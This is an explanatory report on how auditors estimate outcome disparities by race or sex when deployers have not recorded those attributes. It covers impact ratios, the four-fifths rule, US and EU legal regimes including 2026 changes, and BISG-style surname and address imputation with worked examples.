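# Auditing outcomes when the demographic attributes of real users are unrecorded

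## Why the data are missing and what the audit has to estimate

A discrimination audit compares a decision system's results for different groups of people. The system may score credit applications, rank job candidates, pick tax returns for examination or answer questions in a chat window. The groups usually correspond to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. If the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) has recorded each person's group, the auditor can make the basic comparison by counting. Many deployers have no such record. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, does not collect taxpayers' race (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*). In such cases, the auditor has to estimate a difference between groups without knowing who belongs to which.

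### Three deployers without the data

A US company that issues credit cards or car loans must be able to show that it does not discriminate by race, but with narrow exceptions it may not ask applicants their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) starts from this problem. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) explains that the restriction was meant to stop lenders from discriminating deliberately. It also keeps a lender's own compliance staff from checking whether its decisions differ by race. Federal rules do require home mortgage lenders to ask, and the resulting public data let researchers test, on real applications, methods meant for lenders who cannot ask.

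An employer, by contrast, may ask applicants for their demographic attributes and often should. Rules that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with other federal agencies call on employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex, race and ethnic group. In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers mostly from 1979, the agencies suggest a self-identification form for applicants whom the employer does not meet in person. The employer should keep the form apart from the application and out of the hiring decision. Applicants can leave it blank, and those who do may differ from those who fill it in, so the employer's record is incomplete and may be unrepresentative.

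Chatbot operators have usually never asked users for their race or sex. An account needs an email address or a phone number, and nothing in the service depends on those attributes. Asking now would be awkward, since people hesitate to give such details to large institutions they may not trust. The operator may not even have a real surname or a home address from which to guess them. A chatbot also has no obvious equivalent of a hiring or loan decision, so the auditor has to choose an outcome worth comparing, such as how often the chatbot refuses a request or how useful its answers are.

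### Selection rate, outcome disparity and impact ratio

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications from group A and 400 from group B, and selects 200 people from A and 120 from B. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected, so the rates are 50% for A and 30% for B. The outcome disparity is the difference between the groups' average results among the real people a system has judged, which here is 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, it is 30/50, or 0.6.

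Chen and colleagues write the disparity as μ(a) − μ(b), where μ(u) is the mean of the decision Y within group u. Y equals 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, so μ(u) is the rate of favourable decisions in that group. The formula also works for outcomes that vary by degree, such as a credit limit or a rating of a chatbot's answer.

The difference and the ratio can disagree about which system is worse. Selection rates of 10% and 5% give a gap of 5 points and a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 95% and 76% give a gap of 19 points and a ratio of 0.8. Neither number corrects for differences between the applicants. If group B applied with less experience on average, the 20-point gap already includes any effect of that.

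Without the column that records each applicant's group, the employer still knows that it selected 320 of 800 applicants. Even if it also knows that half the applicants belong to each group, A's selection rate could be anywhere from 80 percentage points above B's, if all 320 came from A, to 80 points below, if all 320 came from B. To estimate the disparity, the auditor needs enough outside information or assumptions to narrow that range to something useful.

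### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, US employment practice has had a rule of thumb for when a ratio is low enough to cause concern. That year, the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for a substantially different rate that works against a group. In the example, group B has 120 selections and would need 160, a rate of 40%, to meet the threshold.

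The agencies chose a fixed ratio largely for convenience. A personnel office can calculate a ratio by hand, and when an employer hires few people, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference. In the EEOC questions and answers, the agencies described the ratio as "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to keep enforcement attention on serious discrepancies.

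The same document contains cases in which the rule misfires. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, the ratio is 0.75, and the rule signals adverse impact. Had one more Black applicant got a job in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been the higher of the two, so the agencies would not act on these figures alone. (Chance is no explanation for the gap in the 800-applicant example, which is nearly six times its standard error.)

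Comparing pass rates can also hide a disparity. Suppose that, nationwide, a ban on hiring people with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 looks acceptable. Yet Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to fail, and the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact. An auditor who counts approvals and one who counts refusals can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same decisions, which is a good reason to decide what to count before seeing any results.

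### Whether groups fare differently, and whether the system responds to group

A gap in outcomes between groups of real applicants does not show what caused it. Audits often conflate two questions. One is whether groups fare differently among the real people the system judges. The other is whether the system responds to a group signal (a feature from which it could infer a group, such as a first name or pronoun) when everything else about the case is equal.

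The table illustrates the difference by comparing three lending rules for a hypothetical lender with 100 applicants from group A, 70 of whom have high incomes, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom do. The income-only rule and the rule with a 10-point bonus for group B come from Chen and colleagues; the 20-point bonus is a variation on their figures.

| Lending rule | High-income approval (A, B) | Low-income approval (A, B) | Overall approval (A, B) | Outcome disparity (A minus B) | Effect of changing only the signal from A to B |
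|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 70%, 30% | 40 points | none |
| 10-point bonus for B | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 55%, 45% | 10 points | 10 points up |
| 20-point bonus for B | 70%, 90% | 20%, 40% | 55%, 55% | 0 points | 20 points up |

Under the income rule, replacing the name on an application with one typical of the other group changes nothing, because the decision doesn't depend on the name. The groups still end up 40 points apart because their incomes differ. With the 10-point bonus, group B does worse overall, but any applicant does better by appearing to belong to it. With the 20-point bonus, the outcome disparity disappears and the response to the signal is largest. The impact ratios for group B under the three rules are 0.43, 0.82 and 1, so an auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would flag only the lender that ignores group.

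The answers can also differ because real users seldom give the signal. If a chatbot refuses requests 10 percentage points more often when a user mentions a particular pronoun, but only 2% of the group's conversations contain that pronoun, the group's average refusal rate rises by 0.2 points. An audit of real outcomes would probably miss that increase, even though users who mention the pronoun face the full 10 points.

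### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another and the deployer cannot justify it by a legitimate need.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

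An outcome disparity is relevant to disparate impact, but the complainant also has to show that a particular practice caused it. The employer may defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity, and the complainant can then respond by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A response to a group signal is relevant to disparate treatment, because if a decision changes when only the name does, little else can explain the change. Measurement cannot settle the legal question of whether a deployer that did not know about the response has treated anyone worse "because of" race.

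The standing of disparate impact, and so of the four-fifths rule, is now in dispute. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, published the opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the 1978 Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards hiring by race. In its view, disparate impact is valid only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. Its main objection is to the duty to validate any selection procedure that has an adverse impact, rather than to the four-fifths threshold.

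Former EEOC leaders disagree. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has treated the two prohibitions as compatible in decisions over many years, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The text of the 1991 statute supports their view. The opinion does not bind courts, but it does guide federal agencies, and several have acted on it.

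The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines effective 31 July. This has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind interpretive parts of the Guidelines effective January 2027 and leave other agencies free to keep applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December.

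Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule making this change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation.

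An impact ratio of 0.6 is therefore less likely to trigger federal enforcement than it was a year ago. It is still relevant, because even the Office of Legal Counsel, which criticizes the doctrine, accepts statistical disparities as one kind of evidence from which to infer intentional discrimination.

### Four routes round the missing attribute

An auditor who wants to know how groups fare among real users can impute the missing attribute, which means estimating it from a proxy, such as a recorded surname or address. For race in the US, the usual tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and address with census tables to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Dong and Wang use the word "imputation" only for estimates that describe a process in the aggregate. They consider guessing an individual's gender in order to act on that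 individual to be different and less defensible.

Instead of imputing demographic attributes, the deployer can ask some of its users to report them and compare outcomes among those who answer. This addresses the same question without guesswork, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on whether the people who answer resemble those who do not.

Another approach is to test the system on synthetic candidates, which are invented applicants or users to whom the auditor assigns a group, so the attribute is never missing. The gap in selection rates between groups of synthetic candidates approximates the disparity among real users only to the extent that the candidates resemble those users. For example, if an auditor tests the lender's income rule with candidates whose incomes have the same distribution in both groups, the gap will be zero, although the gap among the lender's real applicants is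 40 points. Matching the groups in this way instead lets the auditor test how the system responds to the group signal.

A paired test measures that response directly. The auditor takes two cases that differ only in the group signal, runs both through the system and compares the output. The cases may be invented or real applications with the name changed. Either way, the auditor doesn't learn how many real applicants have high incomes, and so can't estimate the overall gap.

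The routes also define groups differently. Self-reported data record how people identify themselves. An auditor who imputes gender from first names records the gender that each name suggests, which is also the only gender a system can respond to if it receives only the name. A transgender woman whose account still carries her former name would count as a woman in the self-reported data and probably as a man in the imputed data.

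## Checking which data the rules allow

Auditors have to check the law before choosing among these methods, because the rules differ by field. US credit-card companies generally cannot ask applicants their race but may estimate it. A New York City employer that screens applicants with software may ask, but may not use estimates in the audit that the city requires.

### What US lenders may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Outside mortgages, the federal rules that implement it, Regulation B, also generally prohibit lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, lists two exceptions. A form may offer an optional title such as Ms. or Mr., and a lender may collect the information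 for a "self-test" of its own compliance.

The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 rule, kept the ban on asking applicants about their demographic attributes but created an exception for self-tests. A lender that uses the exception must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking in order to monitor its compliance, and that federal law forbids discrimination based on the answer or on a refusal to give one. A lender can also test itself without questioning real applicants by sending in invented ones.

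Mortgage lenders must ask anyone applying for a loan to buy or refinance a main home about their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, though the applicant may decline to answer. If the applicant declines and the lender has seen them in person or by video, *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, requires the lender to record ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from appearance or surname. Some of the mortgage records that researchers use to check their estimates are therefore guesses, although the public data flag them. The rule doesn't require lenders to collect this information for home-improvement loans or most home equity lines, so a bank may know a customer's race from one loan and be unable to ask about it for the next.

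Some lenders to small businesses must also collect the owners' race and ethnicity. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of 1 May 2026 reduced the number of lenders covered and dropped loan prices and reasons for denial from the required data. An auditor who relies on these records could compare approval rates but not interest rates.

### Surrogates, BISG and the Ally case

Bank examiners still had to look for discrimination in the files of lenders that could not ask about demographic attributes. Their procedures let them use a surrogate, a recorded fact that stands in for the missing attribute, such as a first name for sex or a surname for Hispanic origin. In 2014 the CFPB published a paper on BISG, the method its analysts used to estimate race.

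The bureau never ordered lenders to adopt BISG, but many did. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for discrimination, and many described BISG as the industry standard. "It's not perfect, but we can all coalesce around [it]," one vendor said. The study also found a drawback to regulators accepting estimates, which is that lenders have little reason to collect self-reported race. Outside mortgages, they generally do not have it, even though the self-test exception would let them ask for it.

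The best-known use of such estimates came in December 2013, when the CFPB and the Justice Department took action against the auto lender Ally. Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate for each buyer, let the dealer add a markup, and shared the income from the markup with the dealer. Ally had no record of borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it and concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to their credit. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to compensate borrowers (about $340 each) and an $18 million penalty. Similar cases against other auto lenders followed between 2014 and 2016.

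Critics, including Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, raised several objections. One was that dealers, not Ally, had set the markups. The agencies replied that Ally's policy had given dealers the discretion and a reason to use it. Another objection, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) recount in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, was that imputed race might be too unreliable to support a case with such large legal and financial consequences. Errors about individual borrowers matter less in an average over many thousands of people, but only if the errors are unrelated to the markup. Tests on mortgage data have found that BISG can overstate gaps.

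The objection is stronger when applied to paying out the money. To compensate people, the agencies needed to know which borrowers belonged to the harmed groups, and a method that gives a tolerable average can still lead them to send a cheque to the wrong person. Dong and Wang likewise distinguish between imputing in the aggregate and acting on a guess about an individual. In 2018 Congress overturned the bureau's guidance on this kind of auto lending, although the settlement stood.

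### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Ally case relied on disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test". The CFPB's 2026 rule, published on 22 April and in force since July, deletes the test. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the regulation now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes designed for particular groups. The bureau has given up the legal theory for which it most needed estimates of race, but those estimates are still necessary because the rule keeps the limits on asking applicants about their demographic attributes.

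The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expects lenders to save on compliance and some consumers to face greater barriers to credit. It had no data to quantify the savings, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The old text of Regulation B cited legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted the test from *Griggs* to apply to credit. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that ECOA prohibits disparate impact. But Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for the industry's lawyers, says the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau, because ECOA lacks the kind of wording that supports disparate-impact claims under other statutes.

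Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington on 27 May, include two companies that sell bias testing, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

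Mortgage lenders are in a different position because the Fair Housing Act also covers their loans, and the Supreme Court has read that law to allow disparate-impact claims. The plaintiffs described in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) stress this contrast. A bank might therefore have good legal reasons to keep auditing its mortgages for outcome disparities and fewer to audit its credit cards.

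### How lenders test in practice

The 35 interviews by Black and colleagues show how lenders used this freedom before the rule changed. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated compliance unit. Lenders typically rated each model by risk, then checked its input variables for protected attributes and close proxies for them. If a model decided approvals or prices, they usually also tested it for disparate impact, often using impact ratios.

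Beyond that, practice varied widely. One lawyer's bank compared a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. Another lawyer's institution often ran no statistical test on models built from ordinary credit data, reasoning that it could defend them as common practice. When a test did find a disparity, some lenders searched thousands of alternative models for one with a smaller gap and nearly the same accuracy. Others removed one variable at a time and retrained, and some rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate. Most lenders tested only for race and sex, although ECOA covers other attributes too. An engineer who had worked with several institutions was not sure that any two of them tested in exactly the same way.

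Supervision was the main reason lenders tested. Financial regulators can send examiners into a lender without any complaint, while the EEOC mostly waits for a worker to file one. Interviewees worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. "They do it because they're afraid of regulation," one vendor said of the industry. The sample contains no small lenders or state regulators, and people who work in compliance have an interest in making their programmes look good. Even so, the interviews suggest that testing will decline as federal examiners stop asking for it.

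### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in New York City. Each year an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and the employer must publish a summary. It does not have to act on the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* and the guidance that followed, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), set out which data the auditor may use, in a fixed order:

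1. The audit must use historical data, meaning records of how the tool judged real candidates. Employers may pool their records, but one that already uses the tool can rely on the pool only if it contributes its own data. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs.
2. The auditor may not use imputed or inferred demographic data. The guidance gives no reason.
3. If there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use other employers' data, on the same condition, or test data, which the rule defines as anything that is not historical. The department has set no threshold for significance and leaves the judgement to the auditor.
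4. The department has set no requirements for how test data are made. The published summary has to explain why the auditor used them and where they came from.

This order has an odd consequence. An employer with three years of good demographic records may not use test data. One that never asked its applicants for their race or sex may do so, because its historical data are insufficient, and nobody prescribes what the test data must look like. (An employer can presumably still run BISG for its own purposes, as long as it does not present the result as the required audit.)

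The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. In an example in the rule, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. The calculation leaves out another 250 people the tool judged, whose sex or race is unknown. If 50 of them were Black, the tool selected 10 of those 50, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the Black selection rate would fall from 43.6% to 40.9% and the ratio to 0.79. The employer has to publish the number of unknowns but not how many of them the tool selected, so a reader can see that the ratio could be wrong but not whether it is too high or too low.

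Finally, the auditor may omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In the same example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio of 0.79 is the only one below 0.8 in the breakdown by sex and race combined, and the auditor could omit it. Omitting it is statistically reasonable, since one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. But very small groups may then never get a ratio, however low their selection rates are.

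New York's State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

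The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The law covers only tools that dominate the decision, so an employer need not publish anything if it gives a score no more weight than its other criteria and never lets the score overrule them. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell whether a missing audit means a violation or an exempt tool. The city has promised improvements, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department across all the laws it administers.

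### Insurance

Insurance regulators have moved towards the lending model, in which the company estimates demographic attributes it has not recorded. Colorado's 2021 law SB21-169 prohibits unfair discrimination resulting from insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms. The state's draft testing framework for life insurers calls for an extension of BISG that also uses first names. In New York, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of 2024, from the Department of Financial Services, covers insurers' use of AI and outside data. Its tests apply to groups whose membership the insurer can either determine from data it has or reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods.

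That condition limits what an audit can cover. Names and addresses reveal a good deal about race, and first names about sex, but neither reveals much about disability. Interviewees in the lending study described the same gap. Xin and colleagues, who compared inferred with self-reported race in car insurance premium data, also warn regulators not to treat inferred race as a simple substitute, since it can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

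New York State's insurance guidance thus allows the kind of inference that New York City's hiring rules forbid. An insurer in the city could estimate its customers' race to audit its prices, but not its job applicants' race for the required audit of its hiring software.

### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an auditor can usually compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data. The prohibition also applies when an auditor infers a sensitive attribute. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of a person's partner can be sensitive data, because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

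Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. They may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. New York City's rule sets the opposite order, with real candidates' data first and test data as the fallback.

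The article covers the company that develops a system but not the deployer, which is often the one that holds the applicants' records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed postponing the high-risk obligations, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. An auditor in the EU should therefore check the article's current wording and the date it applies from.

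### The regimes compared

| Regime | Inferred data | Self-reported data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit other than mortgages | Allowed; BISG is the usual method for race | Lender may not ask, except for a self-test (some small-business lenders must ask) | Allowed as a self-test |
| US mortgages for a main home | Lender records race, ethnicity and sex by sight or surname if an applicant it has seen declines to answer | Lender must ask; applicant may decline | Allowed as a self-test |
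| New York City hiring tools (Local Law 144) | Forbidden in the required audit | First choice, as part of historical data; employer publishes the number of unknowns | Only if historical data are insufficient; no requirements for how they are made |
| Insurance (Colorado draft, New York letter) | Accepted for groups that the insurer can reasonably infer | Usable where the insurer has them | No specific rule |
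| EU high-risk AI systems | Same protection as stated data if the attribute is sensitive | Sensitive attributes only if strictly necessary, with safeguards | Provider must consider them first |

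## Estimating race from a surname and an address

Lenders and insurers that may infer race but cannot ask for it usually hold two useful facts about each customer: a surname and a home address. Surnames reflect ancestry, and Americans of different races often live in different neighbourhoods, so each fact shifts the odds that a person belongs to a given group. BISG uses both. ("Geocoding" means placing an address in a map area, here one for which the census publishes population counts.)

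The method comes from health research, where administrative records often lack patients' race. Researchers had been guessing it from either the address or the surname alone. Fiscella and Fremont discussed both kinds of evidence in a 2006 article. Elliott and colleagues published a method for combining them in 2008, and in 2009 a version that used the Census Bureau's surname list.

### The two census tables

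The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, with the racial breakdown of the people who hold them. Some surnames are close to conclusive. In the 2020 census, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic. In 2010, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 87% of people named Washington were Black and almost 98% of those named Yoder were white. Other surnames indicate race less clearly, and for those the address matters most.

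The other table gives the population of each small area by race. Auditors often use census tracts, of which the 2010 census had 73,057, though they can also use ZIP codes, counties or single blocks. From these counts they calculate the share of each group's national population that lives in the area, which differs from the share of the area's residents who belong to the group. If a tract has 2,000 Black and 1,900 White residents, about half of them are Black, but the tract holds 0.005% of the country's 40 million Black people and 0.001% of its 190 million White people, so the first share is five times the second.

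### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The auditor starts with the probability of each group given the surname, multiplies it by the share of that group living in the person's area, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all groups r′.

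Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White. A person with this name lives in the tract just described, which holds five times as large a share of the nation's Black people as of its White people. The figure for Black is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 and the figure for White is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the person is Black is 2.0/2.6, or 77%. If the person instead lives in a tract with 3,000 White and 210 Black residents, which holds three times as large a share of the nation's White people as of its Black people, the figures become 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the probability falls to 0.4/2.2, or 18%.

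A tract that is half Black raises the estimate from 40% to 77% because Black people are only about 17% of Black and White Americans taken together, so the tract's share is far above average. Simply multiplying the surname's percentages by the tract's would give 41%, because both sets of percentages already reflect the small national Black share and the calculation would count it twice.

### Surnames that are not in the table

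The 2020 table covers about 90% of the population. For everyone else, analysts usually substitute the national racial mix for the missing surname information. The estimate then depends only on the area, so everyone with an unlisted surname in the mixed tract gets the same 51% probability of being Black.

The tenth of the country with unlisted surnames differs from the rest. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, checked two million voters in North Carolina and Florida, where voters report their own race. Hispanic voters made up 31% of those with unlisted surnames and 10% of the rest. A surname can be common in an immigrant community and still be unlisted because it has fewer than 100 bearers nationwide. Estimates are also less accurate for this group. The estimated Hispanic share of North Carolina's tracts was off by an average of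 4.5 percentage points for all voters and 12.2 points for voters with unlisted surnames.

They estimate the missing probabilities from the names. An embedding model, a kind of language model that turns text into a list of numbers, gives similar names similar numbers, so they can estimate the probabilities for a rare surname from common surnames that resemble it. The best version used first, middle and last names, was trained on data from two million voters in four other Southern states, and cut the 12.2-point error to 3.0 points. It did less well for Hispanic voters in Florida, who are more numerous there than in the training states.

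Countries outside the United States often have no table of names by group. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead uses short lists of names typical of each group, which an expert or a large language model can draw up. Similarity to a listed name can't be treated as a probability of membership, because a list of Asian surnames will include Lee, yet most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore sorts similar names into clusters and uses geography to estimate how common each cluster is in each group.

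For example, suppose group A is 20% of one district and 60% of another, and a cluster accounts for 20% of names in the first and 40% in the second. If the cluster is equally common among A's members in both districts, and likewise among everyone else, it must include 60% of A's members and 10% of other people. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each person belongs to A. In tests on Lebanese voter records, which state each person's religious sect, and on the 1900 US census, this method produced well-calibrated probabilities.

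### Adding first names

A first name can distinguish people to whom BISG gives the same probabilities, such as two neighbours who share a surname. BIFSG, which Voicu introduced in 2018, adds one more factor to the formula, the share of each group that has the first name. If the person in the mixed tract has a first name twice as common among Black people as among White people, the figure for Black becomes 0.4 × 5 × 2 = 4.0, the figure for White stays at 0.6, and the probability that the person is Black rises from 77% to 87%.

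Until recently, using first names to estimate race depended on unofficial tables. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, built a table of 4,250 names from mortgage applications. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, compiled much larger tables from the voter files of six Southern states. In April 2026 the Census Bureau published a table of first names by race that covers 91% of the population.

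BIFSG also assumes that first names and surnames are unrelated within a racial group. This is doubtful for Asian Americans, since people of Chinese, Indian or Korean descent tend to have distinctive pairings of the two. The census tables can't correct for this because, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), they count first names and surnames separately.

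### When the tables do not fit the people audited

BISG gives correct probabilities if the census tables describe the audited population accurately and surname and location are independent within each racial group. McCartan and colleagues state both conditions formally and explain how each can fail.

The tables contain errors because the census undercounts minority groups and the Census Bureau adds noise to its figures to protect privacy. The noise makes some entries in the research version of the name tables negative. A count of zero also makes a group's probability zero in the formula above, whatever the other evidence. A 2022 version of the method by Imai, Olivella and Rosenman treats the census figures as uncertain measurements, which mainly helps with smaller groups.

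The tables also go out of date. Before April 2026, the newest surname table came from the 2010 census. Among the top 1,000 names, all but one of the fastest-growing between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). Old tables are therefore probably least reliable for groups growing through immigration.

A deeper problem is that a lender's applicants differ from the general public. Suppose that, in the mixed tract, Black residents apply for a certain credit card half as often as White residents. The figure for the Black category drops from 2.0 to 1.0, and the correct probability for an applicant is 1.0/1.6, or about 63%, but BISG gives 77%. If Black residents applied more often than White residents, BISG would give too low a probability. Neither error could be detected from census data.

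McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national racial mix with that of the audited population, if the auditor knows it. But a lender without race data doesn't know the racial mix of its applicants. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, suggest starting from the racial mix of people with incomes similar to the applicants'. This should bring the starting point closer to the actual applicants, but it can't capture differences in who applies that are unrelated to income.

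### When surname and address are related within a group

The independence condition means that, once a person's race is known, their surname gives no further information about where they live. Few researchers believe this is strictly true. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which applies BISG to the members of an online service, describes the assumption as a useful simplification. It can fail because relatives share surnames and often live near each other, and because broad racial categories such as "Asian" include groups with different surnames and places of settlement. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese.

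Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Asian and 60% are White, and a town has the same share of the nation's Asian population as of its White population. BISG then gives a resident with that surname a 40% probability of being Asian. But if the town's Asian residents are mostly Korean and have the surname three times as often as Asian Americans in general, the weight for Asian becomes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 for White, and the correct probability is 1.2/1.8, or 67%. For a Chinese surname in the same town, BISG would instead overestimate the probability.

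Greengard and Gelman isolated this source of error by running BISG on tables built from the voter files themselves, so the tables matched the population exactly. In Florida, BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. The pattern for Asian and Pacific Islander voters was similar.

Chasalow and colleagues found a much weaker link. In Florida and North Carolina, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names within a racial group, beyond what chance would produce. Two differences in method help reconcile the results. Greengard and Gelman's percentages count every county equally, however few Hispanic voters it has, while the 0.61% describes variation across all voters. Chasalow and colleagues also measured the type of name, so two different Mexican surnames would count as nearly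 the same. This error may therefore matter less for a national lender than for a bank whose customers live in a few rural counties.

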